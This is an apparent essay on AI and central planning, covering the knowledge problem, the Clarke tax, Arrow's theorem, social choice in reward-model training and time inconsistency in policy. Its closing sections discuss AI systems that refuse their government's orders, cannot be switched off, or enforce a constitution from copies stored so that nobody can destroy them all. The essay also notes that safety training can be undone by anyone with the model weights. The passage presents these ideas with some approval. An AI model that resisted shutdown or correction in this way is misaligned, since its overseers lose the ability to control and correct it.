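Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. People could not have told a planner how much they wanted a Walkman, because they wanted one only after it existed.

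A planner could also make a few thousand of an unlikely product to see whether they sell. But somebody has to choose which products to try, and Boettke and colleagues point out that central planning leaves fewer people to spot opportunities. Suppose each of ten investors has an independent one in ten chance of seeing the promise in a strange idea. The chance that at least one backs it is 65 per cent. A planner twice as perceptive as any of them would back it only 20 per cent of the time. Ten copies of the same AI might do little better than one, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The ten investors would also back more failures, but they would lose their own money. A planner could give many people budgets and let them share in the gains and losses, but that would recreate much of a market.

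*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* adds that AI models learn from data that markets have produced, and that only competitive bidding reveals what resources would be worth in other uses. An AI planner trained on past prices might therefore do well at first and get worse as those prices went out of date.

Boettke and colleagues claim that many firms with AI will always use more knowledge between them than one planner with similar tools. That is too strong, because rival firms keep secrets from each other and cannot always coordinate when it would benefit them. But Boettke and colleagues are right that collecting existing knowledge does not replace trying things out.

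### Getting people to reveal what they want

People also have reasons to hide what they know. Cockshott and his co-author Allin Cottrell, who favour planning, wrote in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process* that it must be "in people's interest to supply accurate information". That is fairly easy to arrange for bread, because shoppers who pretend not to want it go without, but much harder for a bridge, which everyone can use once it exists.

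Suppose a bridge costs 90, and Asha, Ben and Carla would each pay 30. It is worth 50 to Asha, 30 to Ben and 20 to Carla. The total value is 100, so the planner should build it. But Carla would lose 10, and if the planner simply asks people what the bridge is worth to them, she can block it by answering zero, which lowers the stated total to 80. Asha could reverse that by claiming 70, and the decision would then depend on how much each of them lied.

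The Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, charges people for the harm they do to others by changing the decision. Without Asha's answer, the planner would not build the bridge, because Ben would break even and Carla would lose 10. Asha's answer changes the decision and costs the others 10, so she pays an extra 10. The planner would still build the bridge if either Ben's or Carla's answer were left out, so neither pays extra.

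| | Value of bridge | Share of cost | Clarke tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 20 | 30 | 0 | −10 |

Asha cannot lower her tax by understating her value, because the tax depends only on what Ben and Carla say. If she said less than 40, she would lose the bridge and her gain of 10. Carla could still block the bridge by saying less than 10, but that would cost Asha 20, so Carla would owe a tax of 20 to avoid a loss of 10. A person benefits from changing the decision only if they gain more from the change than the others lose. Everyone therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever the others say.

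The planner now has 10 to dispose of. If it gave the money back to Asha, the tax would no longer discourage her from exaggerating. If it gave a third to each person, Ben and Carla would gain by pushing up Asha's tax. By saying 21 instead of 30, Ben would raise her tax from 10 to 19 and his own share from 3.33 to 6.33. Carla could raise her share to 5 by saying 15. If they both did this, the stated values would total 86 and the planner would not build the bridge. So the money has to go to people whose answers do not affect the tax, such as the residents of another town. But the bridge was worth only 10 more than it cost, so giving away the 10 leaves Asha, Ben and Carla no better off as a group than they would be without the bridge.

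Asha and Ben could also cheat together. If Ben said 40, Asha would owe no tax and Ben would still owe none, so she could pay him 5 for the lie and both would gain.

More computing power does not remove these difficulties, since the sums can be done by hand. In general, no scheme can always choose the efficient option, make truth-telling best whatever others say, and balance its budget. A planner who knows how likely people are to hold each value can sometimes balance the budget, but only if people expect each other to answer honestly. Better data could help the planner estimate those likelihoods. The Clarke tax also counts a pound of benefit equally whoever receives it, but how to combine preferences once the planner knows them is a separate question.

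The problem may remain even if citizens are unselfish. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) study people who act to give each other the best result. They prove that if people may rank the options in any order, the only efficient rules a planner can reliably put into practice are dictatorial, meaning one particular person always gets their first choice. This result applies to a special kind of altruism. They also cite a model in which greater concern for others tends to bring spending on public goods closer to the efficient level.

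### Inferring wants from behaviour

An AI planner might not need to ask people what the bridge is worth to them, because it could estimate this from their ferry trips and other journeys. If its estimates are correct and it divides the cost in proportion to them, Asha pays 45, Ben 27 and Carla 18. All three gain and no money is left over, so this works better than the Clarke tax.

But once Asha learns how the planner sets her bill, she has a reason to take the ferry less often. If this lowers the planner's estimate of her value from 50 to 40, the estimates still add up to 90, which is enough for the bridge, and she pays 40 instead of 45. She will do it if she loses less than 5 by missing those trips. If Ben and Carla do the same, the total falls below 90 and the planner won't build the bridge. The surgeon in the optimal tax example did the same kind of thing by earning no more than a clerk.

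Cosmos Institute argues that people's outlook changes when a planner observes it and acts on it, so there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured". It offers no evidence of how much people would change, and that probably depends on how the planner uses the data. In a city of a million people, one commuter's trips hardly affect whether the city builds a bridge, so commuters have little reason to change their habits if everyone pays the same. They would all have a reason to if each commuter's bill depended on their own trips. An AI could look for signs that commuters were faking their habits, and it could use records from before anyone knew about the scheme, but those records would become less useful as people's lives changed.

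### When ignorance protects the subjects

Mises assumed for the sake of argument that planners meant well, and said that even angels could not run a socialist economy with only human reason. In *Relaxing Benevolence*, Crampton and Farrant consider planners who want the surplus for themselves, and argue that people ruled by such planners should be glad the planners are ignorant.

The earlier monopolist shows why. It charges 60, makes a profit of 1,600 and leaves buyers with a surplus of 800. If it knew the most that each buyer would pay for each unit, it could charge that amount. It would then sell the efficient 80 units, make 3,200 and leave buyers with no surplus. Total surplus would rise from 2,400 to 3,200, so an economist who looked only at the total would see an improvement. A selfish planner with full knowledge could do this with every product, and could also pay each worker the lowest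 wage they would accept.

Crampton and Farrant cite Olson's account of how Stalin taxed very heavily the wages people would have earned anyway, but taxed extra earnings lightly or not at all so that people kept working.

They also expect better planning tools to attract worse planners, because there would be more to extract. A well-meaning ruler might have to extract just as much to pay for defence against a selfish contender.

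An ignorant planner can also do terrible harm. Crampton and Farrant reply that even a selfish ruler will abandon a plan that is ruining the country, as Lenin dropped grain requisitioning and price controls when famine threatened his regime. They allow one exception, a planner too stupid to give up a failing plan but clever enough to use a good one, and think it unlikely. Mao's Great Leap Forward suggests that it is more likely than they think. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. More accurate information might have saved many lives, even under a ruler who cared little about his subjects.

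Whether better information is worth the risk depends on how likely the ruler is to be selfish. In the earlier comparison, subjects kept 8 under an autocrat and 27 under a planner. A ruler who knew how much each person could afford would be able to use lump-sum taxes, which would leave the planner's subjects with 64 and the autocrat's with only what they needed to survive. If we count that as zero, better information raises the subjects' expected income when the chance of a benevolent ruler is above about 18 per cent. But losing the last 8 hurts more than losing 8 out of 64. If well-being is the square root of income, as in the first planner example, the chance has to be above about 50 per cent.

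Citizens may be able to limit what a planner knows without leaving it ignorant. A planner can forecast the demand for bread from total sales, but it needs individual records to charge each person the most they would pay. A constitution could let the planner see the totals but not the records. This restriction would work like Brennan and Buchanan's limit on what a government may tax, and it would also depend on someone being able to enforce it.

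## Whether there is one social welfare to maximise

Even an honest planner who knows every fact about the economy and exactly how each person ranks every policy has to decide what to do when those rankings differ. When the first planner divided 15 units between two people, the division depended on weights that someone had chosen beforehand. Nobody would need to choose weights if the planner could work out society's own ranking from its members' rankings.

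### Majorities that go round in a circle

A town has money for one project. Asha prefers a hospital to a school and a school to a park. Ben's order is school, park, hospital, and Carla's is park, hospital, school. Asha and Carla outvote Ben to put the hospital above the school, and Asha and Ben outvote Carla to put the school above the park. The hospital should then beat the park, but Ben and Carla both prefer the park. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

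Whatever a planner built to carry out the majority's wishes, a majority would prefer something else. If the town votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of voters cannot cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are in either direction from a favourite. The middle voter's favourite then wins. The vote on the pollution tax had a clear winner for this reason. But a planner also has to divide resources, and as the parties bidding for three voters showed, any division of a fixed sum can lose to another. If the three voters split £300 as 200, 100 and 0, the second and third would prefer 0, 200 and 100. The first and third would then prefer 100, 0 and 200,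 and the first and second would vote to go back to the original split.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other procedure could turn individual rankings into a social one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he set in their modern form:

1. The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
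3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
5. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Borda counting, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, avoids cycles but lets other options affect the comparison between two. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, B beats A by 11 points to 10. One voter then moves B from second place to last, and A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The voter who moved B preferred A all along, so Borda counting also rewards people for misreporting their rankings.

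The town could get a consistent ranking by adopting Asha's. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson conclude from Arrow's theorem that only a single will can guarantee consistency, which is a problem for a planner that is supposed to serve everyone.

The theorem does not show that a planner's objective must be inconsistent. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed there would be "a new world and a new order", and that the new social ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. On this view, which Paul Samuelson shared, a planner needs only one ranking, for the preferences people actually have. Arrow's last condition should therefore not be imposed, because it compares what the planner would do under different sets of preferences. The objection is sound, but it helps only a planner who already has ethical grounds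 for ranking the options, which the rankings of Asha, Ben and Carla do not supply.

### Buchanan's objection

Buchanan thought it was a mistake to look for society's ranking at all. He had written in 1949 that the state has no ends beyond those of its members. In a 1954 article, quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), he wrote that voting and markets both rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, he and Tullock describe a group decision as the result of combining people's separate choices through a voting rule. They saw no reason to expect such results to be orderly, or to want them to be, since a cycle is a defect only if society is something like a person, who ought to have consistent preferences.

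Buchanan recalled in 2003 that he had thought cycles might even be desirable, because they give people who lose one vote a chance to win the next. For example, if the three voters dividing £300 each year went round the cycle once, each would receive £300 over the three years. If the first two instead formed a lasting majority and took £150 each every year, the third would never get anything.

In the second edition of his book, Arrow replied that a social ranking should be free of cycles so that the choice does not depend on the path taken to it. In the town's case, the path was the order of the votes. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on the decision. The voters can divide next year's money differently, but once the town has built a hospital it cannot easily replace it with a park, so whoever set the order of the votes has determined the outcome for decades.

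Buchanan later applied the same reasoning to taxes, which he saw as what people give in exchange for public services. In a 1976 paper quoted by DBx, he wrote that no social welfare function "exists independently of the mutual adjustment process itself". On this view, an economist can't work out the fair or efficient tax system in advance, because it is whatever people would accept after bargaining over taxes and services.

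### Agreement as the test

If society has no preferences of its own, a planner needs some other way to tell whether a policy is an improvement. Buchanan adopted Wicksell's answer that everyone should agree to the policy. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, he and Tullock treat an economist's proposal as a hypothesis that everybody could gain, and a vote as a test of that hypothesis. As in the bargain over the pollution tax, the winners may have to compensate the losers. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the neighbours £1,500 and a filter costs £1,000. The neighbours could pay the factory £1,200 to fit one, and both sides would be better off.

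Buchanan and Tullock did not want every law to need unanimous support. A minority that loses a vote can be harmed by a decision it never agreed to, but reaching agreement takes time and effort, especially when any one person can hold out for a better deal. Suppose a rule requires a share s of citizens to agree, and each citizen expects to lose 100(1 − s)² from decisions that go against them and 25s² from time spent bargaining. The total loss is smallest when s is 80 per cent, where it is 20, compared with about 31 under a simple majority and 25 under unanimity. If the losses from bargaining were four times as large, a simple majority would be best. Wicksell suggested a threshold of five-sixths.

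They expected people to agree on such a rule in advance, for the same reason that voters might agree to cap the pollution tax. But they admitted in a footnote that sharp differences between people could prevent even this agreement.

The usual objection to requiring unanimity is that it protects the status quo. A slaveholder, for example, could veto abolition until someone paid him enough. According to the foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, some early reviewers called the book conservative for this reason. The foreword replies that the book led to a great deal of research on alternatives to ordinary majority voting, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection. In the factory example, the neighbours pay to stop the factory from damaging their homes because it is free to pollute before the vote. If the vote started from clean air, the factory would need their consent to pollute and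 would have to fit the filter or compensate them. Everyone might agree to either arrangement, so agreement can't show which is fair.

A planner that followed the unanimity standard would need a starting point instead of weights, and the starting point would influence the outcome much as weights do. In the first planner example, somebody would veto any move between the equal split and the split of 12 and 3, so whichever came first would stay.

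### Comparing people's well-being

Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings. He left out the strength of their preferences because he shared the earlier doubts about comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework to include numbers for each person's well-being. He found that Arrow's impossibility remains if each person's well-being is measured on a separate scale, but disappears if the planner can compare one person's well-being with another's.

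The table gives numbers that match the three people's rankings.

| | Hospital | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Carla | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| Total if Ben's numbers are doubled | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Worst-off person | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A planner that adds up the numbers avoids the cycle and builds the hospital. But if one point on Ben's scale stands for twice as much well-being as a point on the others' scales, the school has the highest total. A planner that follows the philosopher John Rawls and gives priority to the worst-off person would build the park. So Sen's way around the theorem works, but any of the three projects can be chosen, depending on how the planner compares people's well-being and whether it maximises the total or gives priority to the worst-off person.

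Evidence can narrow the choice. Nearly everyone would agree that a meal does more for someone who is starving than for someone who has just eaten, but it is much harder to say whether a school would do more for Ben than a park would for Carla.

A planner could also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by asking people to grade each project, for example as "good" or "poor", and ranking the projects by their median grade. This method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, and late in life Arrow accepted that his framework had left it out. However, it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good", so it again requires a comparison between people.

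### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that social welfare has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, like the one the first planner maximised, if three assumptions hold. The assumptions are that each person chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is.

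Suppose two people can each have a utility of 2 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each expects 2 either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be too. The average social value of the two unequal outcomes therefore equals the value of the equal one. Applied to every gamble, the same reasoning implies that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A critic who cares about equality for its own sake might reject the claim that society must be indifferent, and prefer the certain outcome because the coin always leaves one person with a utility of 0. Buchanan would have rejected an earlier step, since he saw no reason why a society should choose consistently.

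A planner who accepts the theorem still cannot get the weights from it. Doubling all of Ben's utilities does not change his choices between gambles, so those choices cannot show whether his numbers in the table should count once or twice. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being each member of society. That person would still have to decide whether it is worse to be Ben without a school or Carla without a park.

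### Training AI models on people who disagree

Developers of AI systems face this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two of a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score highly. If the annotators disagree, the scores have to combine their views somehow.

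*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should deliberately choose the method for combining people's preferences. In its example, 23 people rank three options, which could be answers to the same question. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Borda counting puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. A third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of these majorities, the one for A over B, so B wins.

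Standard training already makes this choice. It usually assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between the answers' scores, with a one-point lead giving the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, since A cannot score above B, B above C and C above A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the method ranks answers as Borda counting does. With these 23 annotators, and all three answers compared equally often, it would favour C. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice, which amounts to counting how many pairwise contests each answer wins. Here each answer wins one, so they tie. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026),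 in *Differential Voting*, show that developers can get other voting rules by changing the loss function, the formula that measures the reward model's errors during training.

Borda counting favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding a near-copy of one answer can also change the winner. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. The developer then adds a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. Against a randomly chosen rival, A still wins 60 per cent of the time, but B now wins 70 per cent, because it beats A 40 per cent of the time and its paraphrase every time. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to crowded groups of similar answers, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

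In practice a reward model cannot score every answer separately, and this can violate even the condition that society should prefer what everyone prefers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility may rank one answer below another although every annotator preferred it. This can happen when getting that comparison wrong lets the model fit the others more closely.

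Adding annotators would not solve the problem Sen identified. If 60 annotators slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, the votes look the same as if everyone cared equally. Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases, but only under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that some annotators may have had no preference until a developer asked for one.

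Researchers disagree about how far Arrow's theorem applies here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results suggestive rather than decisive, because training uses probabilities and scores as well as rankings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This result cannot hold for every kind of disagreement, because Black's result rules out cycles when opinions lie along a line.

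One response to cycles is to let the model vary its answers. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would be preferred to it on average. For the 23 annotators, the model would give A about 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent. Halpern and colleagues report that this approach also limits the worst-case loss of total welfare about as well as any method can with only one comparison from each annotator. Like Buchanan's rotation, it suits choices that can be made differently each time, such as a chatbot's answers, but not choices that are hard to divide or reverse, such as whether a town builds a hospital.

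*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, and that each user should have a model suited to their own. This would work for a writing assistant, as one person's preferred style need not affect anyone else, but not for a pollution tax, because neighbours who disagree about the tax still breathe the same air. Developers could train a separate reward model for each group of citizens, but a planner setting a single tax would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

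## Why a benevolent planner breaks its own promises

Suppose a planner knows every relevant fact about the economy and cares only about maximizing a social welfare function that citizens have agreed on. This planner can still do worse than one with less freedom, because the policy that is best to announce today may no longer be best to carry out tomorrow. Economists call this time inconsistency.

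Until 1977, the case for binding policymakers with rules looked weak, because a policymaker free to choose could always do whatever a good rule required (Fischer 1988). Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how a benevolent planner comes to break its own promises, even assuming that society has an agreed objective and that policymakers know what their actions will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that people have obvious reasons to complain about a government if it is a greedy despot or if their goals conflict with one another's. Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even when every household is identical.

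### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where the government does not want houses built. Suppose 100 families would each gain £20,000 by building there instead of on higher ground, but a flood would later do £50,000 of damage to each house. Levees costing taxpayers £3 million would prevent the damage. If the families expect no levees, they build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, a benevolent government will spend £3 million to prevent £5 million of damage. Families who foresee this build on the plain and gain £2 million between them, so society is £1 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

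No official in this story is selfish, and nobody is mistaken about the facts. The government could promise never to build levees, but the families know it would break the promise for good reasons. A law against building on the plain works better because it takes effect before there are any houses to protect.

A tax on capital creates the same temptation. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will earn 130, and the planner promises to take only 20 of that in tax. The planner raises the rest of its revenue from wages, and each pound of wage tax discourages work worth 20p. Once the factory exists, taxing it cannot discourage anyone from building it. The planner could then take the full 130, cut wage taxes by 110, and gain 22 in extra output. An investor who expects this won't build the factory, and society loses the 30 it would have earned above its cost.

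Kydland and Prescott saw this in proposals to tax the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters correctly argued that the tax would not affect past decisions, but companies that expected more such taxes would invest less in new wells. Similarly, workers who control a government might want a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save more when they feel their wealth is safe, and the extra capital raises wages. Governments already accept this reasoning for patents. Once someone has invented a drug, letting every firm copy it would be efficient, but few people would recommend cancelling patents whenever an invention appears.

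A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's mathematics shows what these cases have in common. Let p be a future policy and x what people do beforehand, which depends on the policy they expect, so x = X(p). Social welfare is S(x, p). Before anyone acts, the best policy satisfies

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x) × X′(p) = 0.

The second term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions. By the time the planner carries out the policy, people have already made those decisions, so the planner drops this term and chooses the p at which ∂S/∂p = 0. The two policies are the same only if people's decisions do not depend on what they expect, or if a small change in those decisions would not affect welfare.

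### Inflation without extra output

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) developed Kydland and Prescott's other main example, inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall and firms hire more people.

Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect and y the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, with y = π − πᵉ. The planner dislikes inflation and would like output to be 4 per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies keep normal output too low. It tries to minimise the loss

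π² + 0.5(y − 4)².

For any expectation πᵉ, the loss is smallest when π = (4 + πᵉ)/3. If people expect no inflation, the planner chooses 1.33 per cent. If they expect 1 per cent, it chooses 1.67 per cent. The planner's choice matches what people expect only when they expect 2 per cent.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
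| People believe the promise and the planner breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| People foresee what the planner will do | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| People expect 2 but the planner delivers zero | 2 | 0 | −2 | 18 |

The planner would do best by promising zero inflation, being believed, and then breaking the promise, but people who understand its goals will not believe it. Inflation settles at 2 per cent, output stays at its normal level, and the loss is 12, compared with 8 if people had believed the promise and the planner had kept it. Choosing zero inflation when people expect 2 per cent would cause a recession and raise the loss to 18.

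Some economists doubt that this planner is benevolent. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) objects that Barro and Gordon's policymaker has different goals from the public's, with "a shade of malevolence or dishonesty". The model does not require this difference, because everyone might want the economy to produce more while each worker wants to avoid agreeing to a wage that inflation will erode. But a policymaker may not act on the temptation to inflate. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1998 that central bankers can avoid the problem by not trying to push output above its normal level.

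The temptation can also come from inflation's effect on investment. In *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), unexpected inflation shifts wealth to people who have borrowed to invest and are readier to take risks, which makes risky investments cheaper to finance. Households foresee this and adjust their investments. Expected inflation and the extra return that investors demand for taking risks both end up higher than under a planner who can commit.

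### Rules, reputation and conservative central bankers

Kydland and Prescott proposed making policymakers follow rules because choosing the best action at each moment leads to a worse result, even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil". However, a rule may prevent a useful response to a shock. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that requires the same action whatever happens, such as never providing flood relief, from one that specifies in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances.

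In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose that after people have set their wages, a shock raises or lowers output by 3 percentage points with equal probability, and the central banker can respond with inflation. The table gives society's average loss under the original formula for shocks of this size and twice this size.

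| | Shocks of 3 | Shocks of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner free to choose each year | 15 | 24 |
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 12.5 | 26 |
| Central banker who gives inflation four times society's weight | 11.9 | 22.9 |
| Binding rule with the best response to each shock | 11 | 20 |

The strict rule is better than freedom when shocks are small, but worse when they are large. Rogoff's banker does better than both in these examples, because average inflation is only 0.5 per cent and the banker still responds to shocks, though less than society would like. So society can do better with a policymaker who does not share its goals. An AI planner trained to minimise society's exact loss function would be the planner in the first row.

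Concern for its reputation may also lead a planner to keep its promises. In the example without shocks, breaking a believed promise saves 2.67 in the first year. If people then expect 2 per cent inflation for one year before trusting the planner again, the loss in that year is 12 instead of 8. The planner therefore keeps its promise if it values next year's losses at two-thirds or more of this year's. If it values them at only 40 per cent, perhaps because it may soon lose office, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 0.5 per cent. If people would never trust it again, even this impatient planner would keep a promise of zero. The result depends on how long people distrust the planner after a broken promise, which the model doesn't explain. In their own version, Barro and Gordon found that fear of losing credibility can enforce some rules but generally not the ideal one.

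Many governments have combined these remedies by giving an independent central bank an inflation target. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. It averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland but more than 7 per cent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment. Barro and Gordon's model would suggest this result, since higher inflation in that model does not produce extra output.

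The comparison does not prove that independence lowered inflation. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation may have produced both low inflation and an independent central bank. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that inflation in developing countries had little to do with a central bank's legal independence, but was higher where governors lost their jobs more often. Better evidence comes from Britain in May 1997, when the new government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Expected inflation, as implied by bond prices, fell within days, before the Bank could have affected actual inflation.

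Delegation also brings back the concerns of public choice. *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) notes that independent policymakers reduce time inconsistency only if they do not seek rents in other ways. The rules that stop ministers from dismissing a central banker for resisting inflation also make it harder to dismiss one who favours banks.

### Why a ruler cannot sign a binding contract

A promise to keep a central bank independent usually rests on a law, which a government with enough votes can repeal. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) gives a general reason why such promises are fragile. The state enforces contracts between citizens, but nobody outside the state can enforce a contract against whoever controls it.

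The autocrat from the earlier example kept 4 a year and left his subjects with 8, while a planner would have left them with 27. The subjects could offer him 10 a year to govern like the planner. He would gain 6 and they would gain 9. But once he had their money, he could put the tax back up to 50 per cent. If he gave up power first, they could stop paying him. Both sides would miss out on these gains because whoever held power could break the bargain.

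In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this reasoning in a laboratory and found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when one side could commit more than the other.

Under Acemoglu's argument, a ruler may still keep promises to protect a reputation, or because breaking them would provoke a revolt. In a 2008 study, Acemoglu and three colleagues found that making central banks independent lowered inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints. Politicians under weak constraints could ignore the new law, and policy under strong constraints was already less distorted. Where the reform did reduce inflation, government spending tended to rise, perhaps because politicians who could no longer use monetary policy turned to spending instead.

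### Whether an AI planner could keep its word

An AI planner that works out the best action each year, taking people's expectations as given, makes the same choice as the planner in the model. More computing power would speed up the calculation, but the planner would still choose 2 per cent inflation.

Kydland and Prescott simulated a planner that also kept re-estimating how firms invest. Each time, it set a tax credit for investment on the assumption that firms' behaviour would not change. Firms responded to the new policy, so the planner updated its estimate and revised the credit. In one case the first two rounds helped, but performance got worse after the third and ended up well below what a constant credit would have achieved. In another, each round caused larger swings in the economy. An AI planner retrained each year on the latest data could make the same mistake.

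A planner that chose a whole policy, knowing that people would come to expect it, would choose zero inflation and stick to it. Kydland and Prescott blamed the problem on the lack of a mechanism that makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their policy affected people's earlier decisions. Training the planner might provide one. If developers score each decision separately, with expectations already fixed, they reward the planner for inflating. But if they score a complete policy in a simulation where households learn to predict it, zero inflation produces a loss of 8 and yearly reoptimising a loss of 12, so training favours a planner that keeps its promise.

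*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Hinterlang and Taenzer trained a simulated central bank to set interest rates in a model of the American economy from 1987 to 2007. The rule it learned reduced the bank's loss by more than 35 per cent compared with both common formulas and the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. The rule also kept inflation and output steadier in 11 other economic models. This is good evidence that training can find useful rules, but it does not show whether the public would trust a real bank to keep following one.

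Trust matters even if the planner would never break its promise. Suppose the planner will always deliver zero inflation, but people think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will retrain it to set whatever inflation looks best that year. They expect inflation of 0.8 per cent on average. If nobody retrains the planner, output falls 0.8 per cent below normal and the loss is 11.5, almost as high as if the planner had made no promise.

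*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why this doubt is hard to remove. It asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Those countries would need to know that a system would refuse orders to threaten them and that nobody had altered it since they checked. Anyone with access to the numbers that make up a trained model can easily undo much of its safety training. The other countries would also have to rule out secret systems, and successors that the first system helped to build.

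Patell and Guest add that a promise made now may not bind a country that later becomes much more powerful, because today's penalties could seem trivial by then and new leaders may have different aims. Citizens would have the same reasons to doubt an AI planner's promises, since whoever could revise its objective might want something else next year.

### AI systems as commitment devices

Some researchers hope that AI could make promises more credible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines a commitment device as something that compels a person to keep a commitment, either by changing the incentives, for example with a penalty, or by removing options. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes the second kind for states. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions unless these broke a chosen treaty, so the government could not use them to cheat. Similarly, a country could run its monetary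 policy through a system that refused any order to exceed the inflation target.

This would make it harder to break a promise secretly. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if a commitment depends on how developers have altered an agent, the user may be able to escape the commitment by shutting the agent down. A finance minister could switch off an AI system that refused to inflate, then set interest rates by hand. Acemoglu's problem then returns, because the system binds the government only while the government leaves it running. Thompson notes that if the system were too powerful to switch off, no third party could enforce people's contracts with it.

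Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a stronger arrangement. Decision-makers could give an AI system the goal and the power to enforce a constitution, and store copies of the system in several places so that nobody could easily destroy them all. They could later reload the original to check whether newer versions still followed the constitution. If this worked, it would resolve much of the doubt about retraining and successors.

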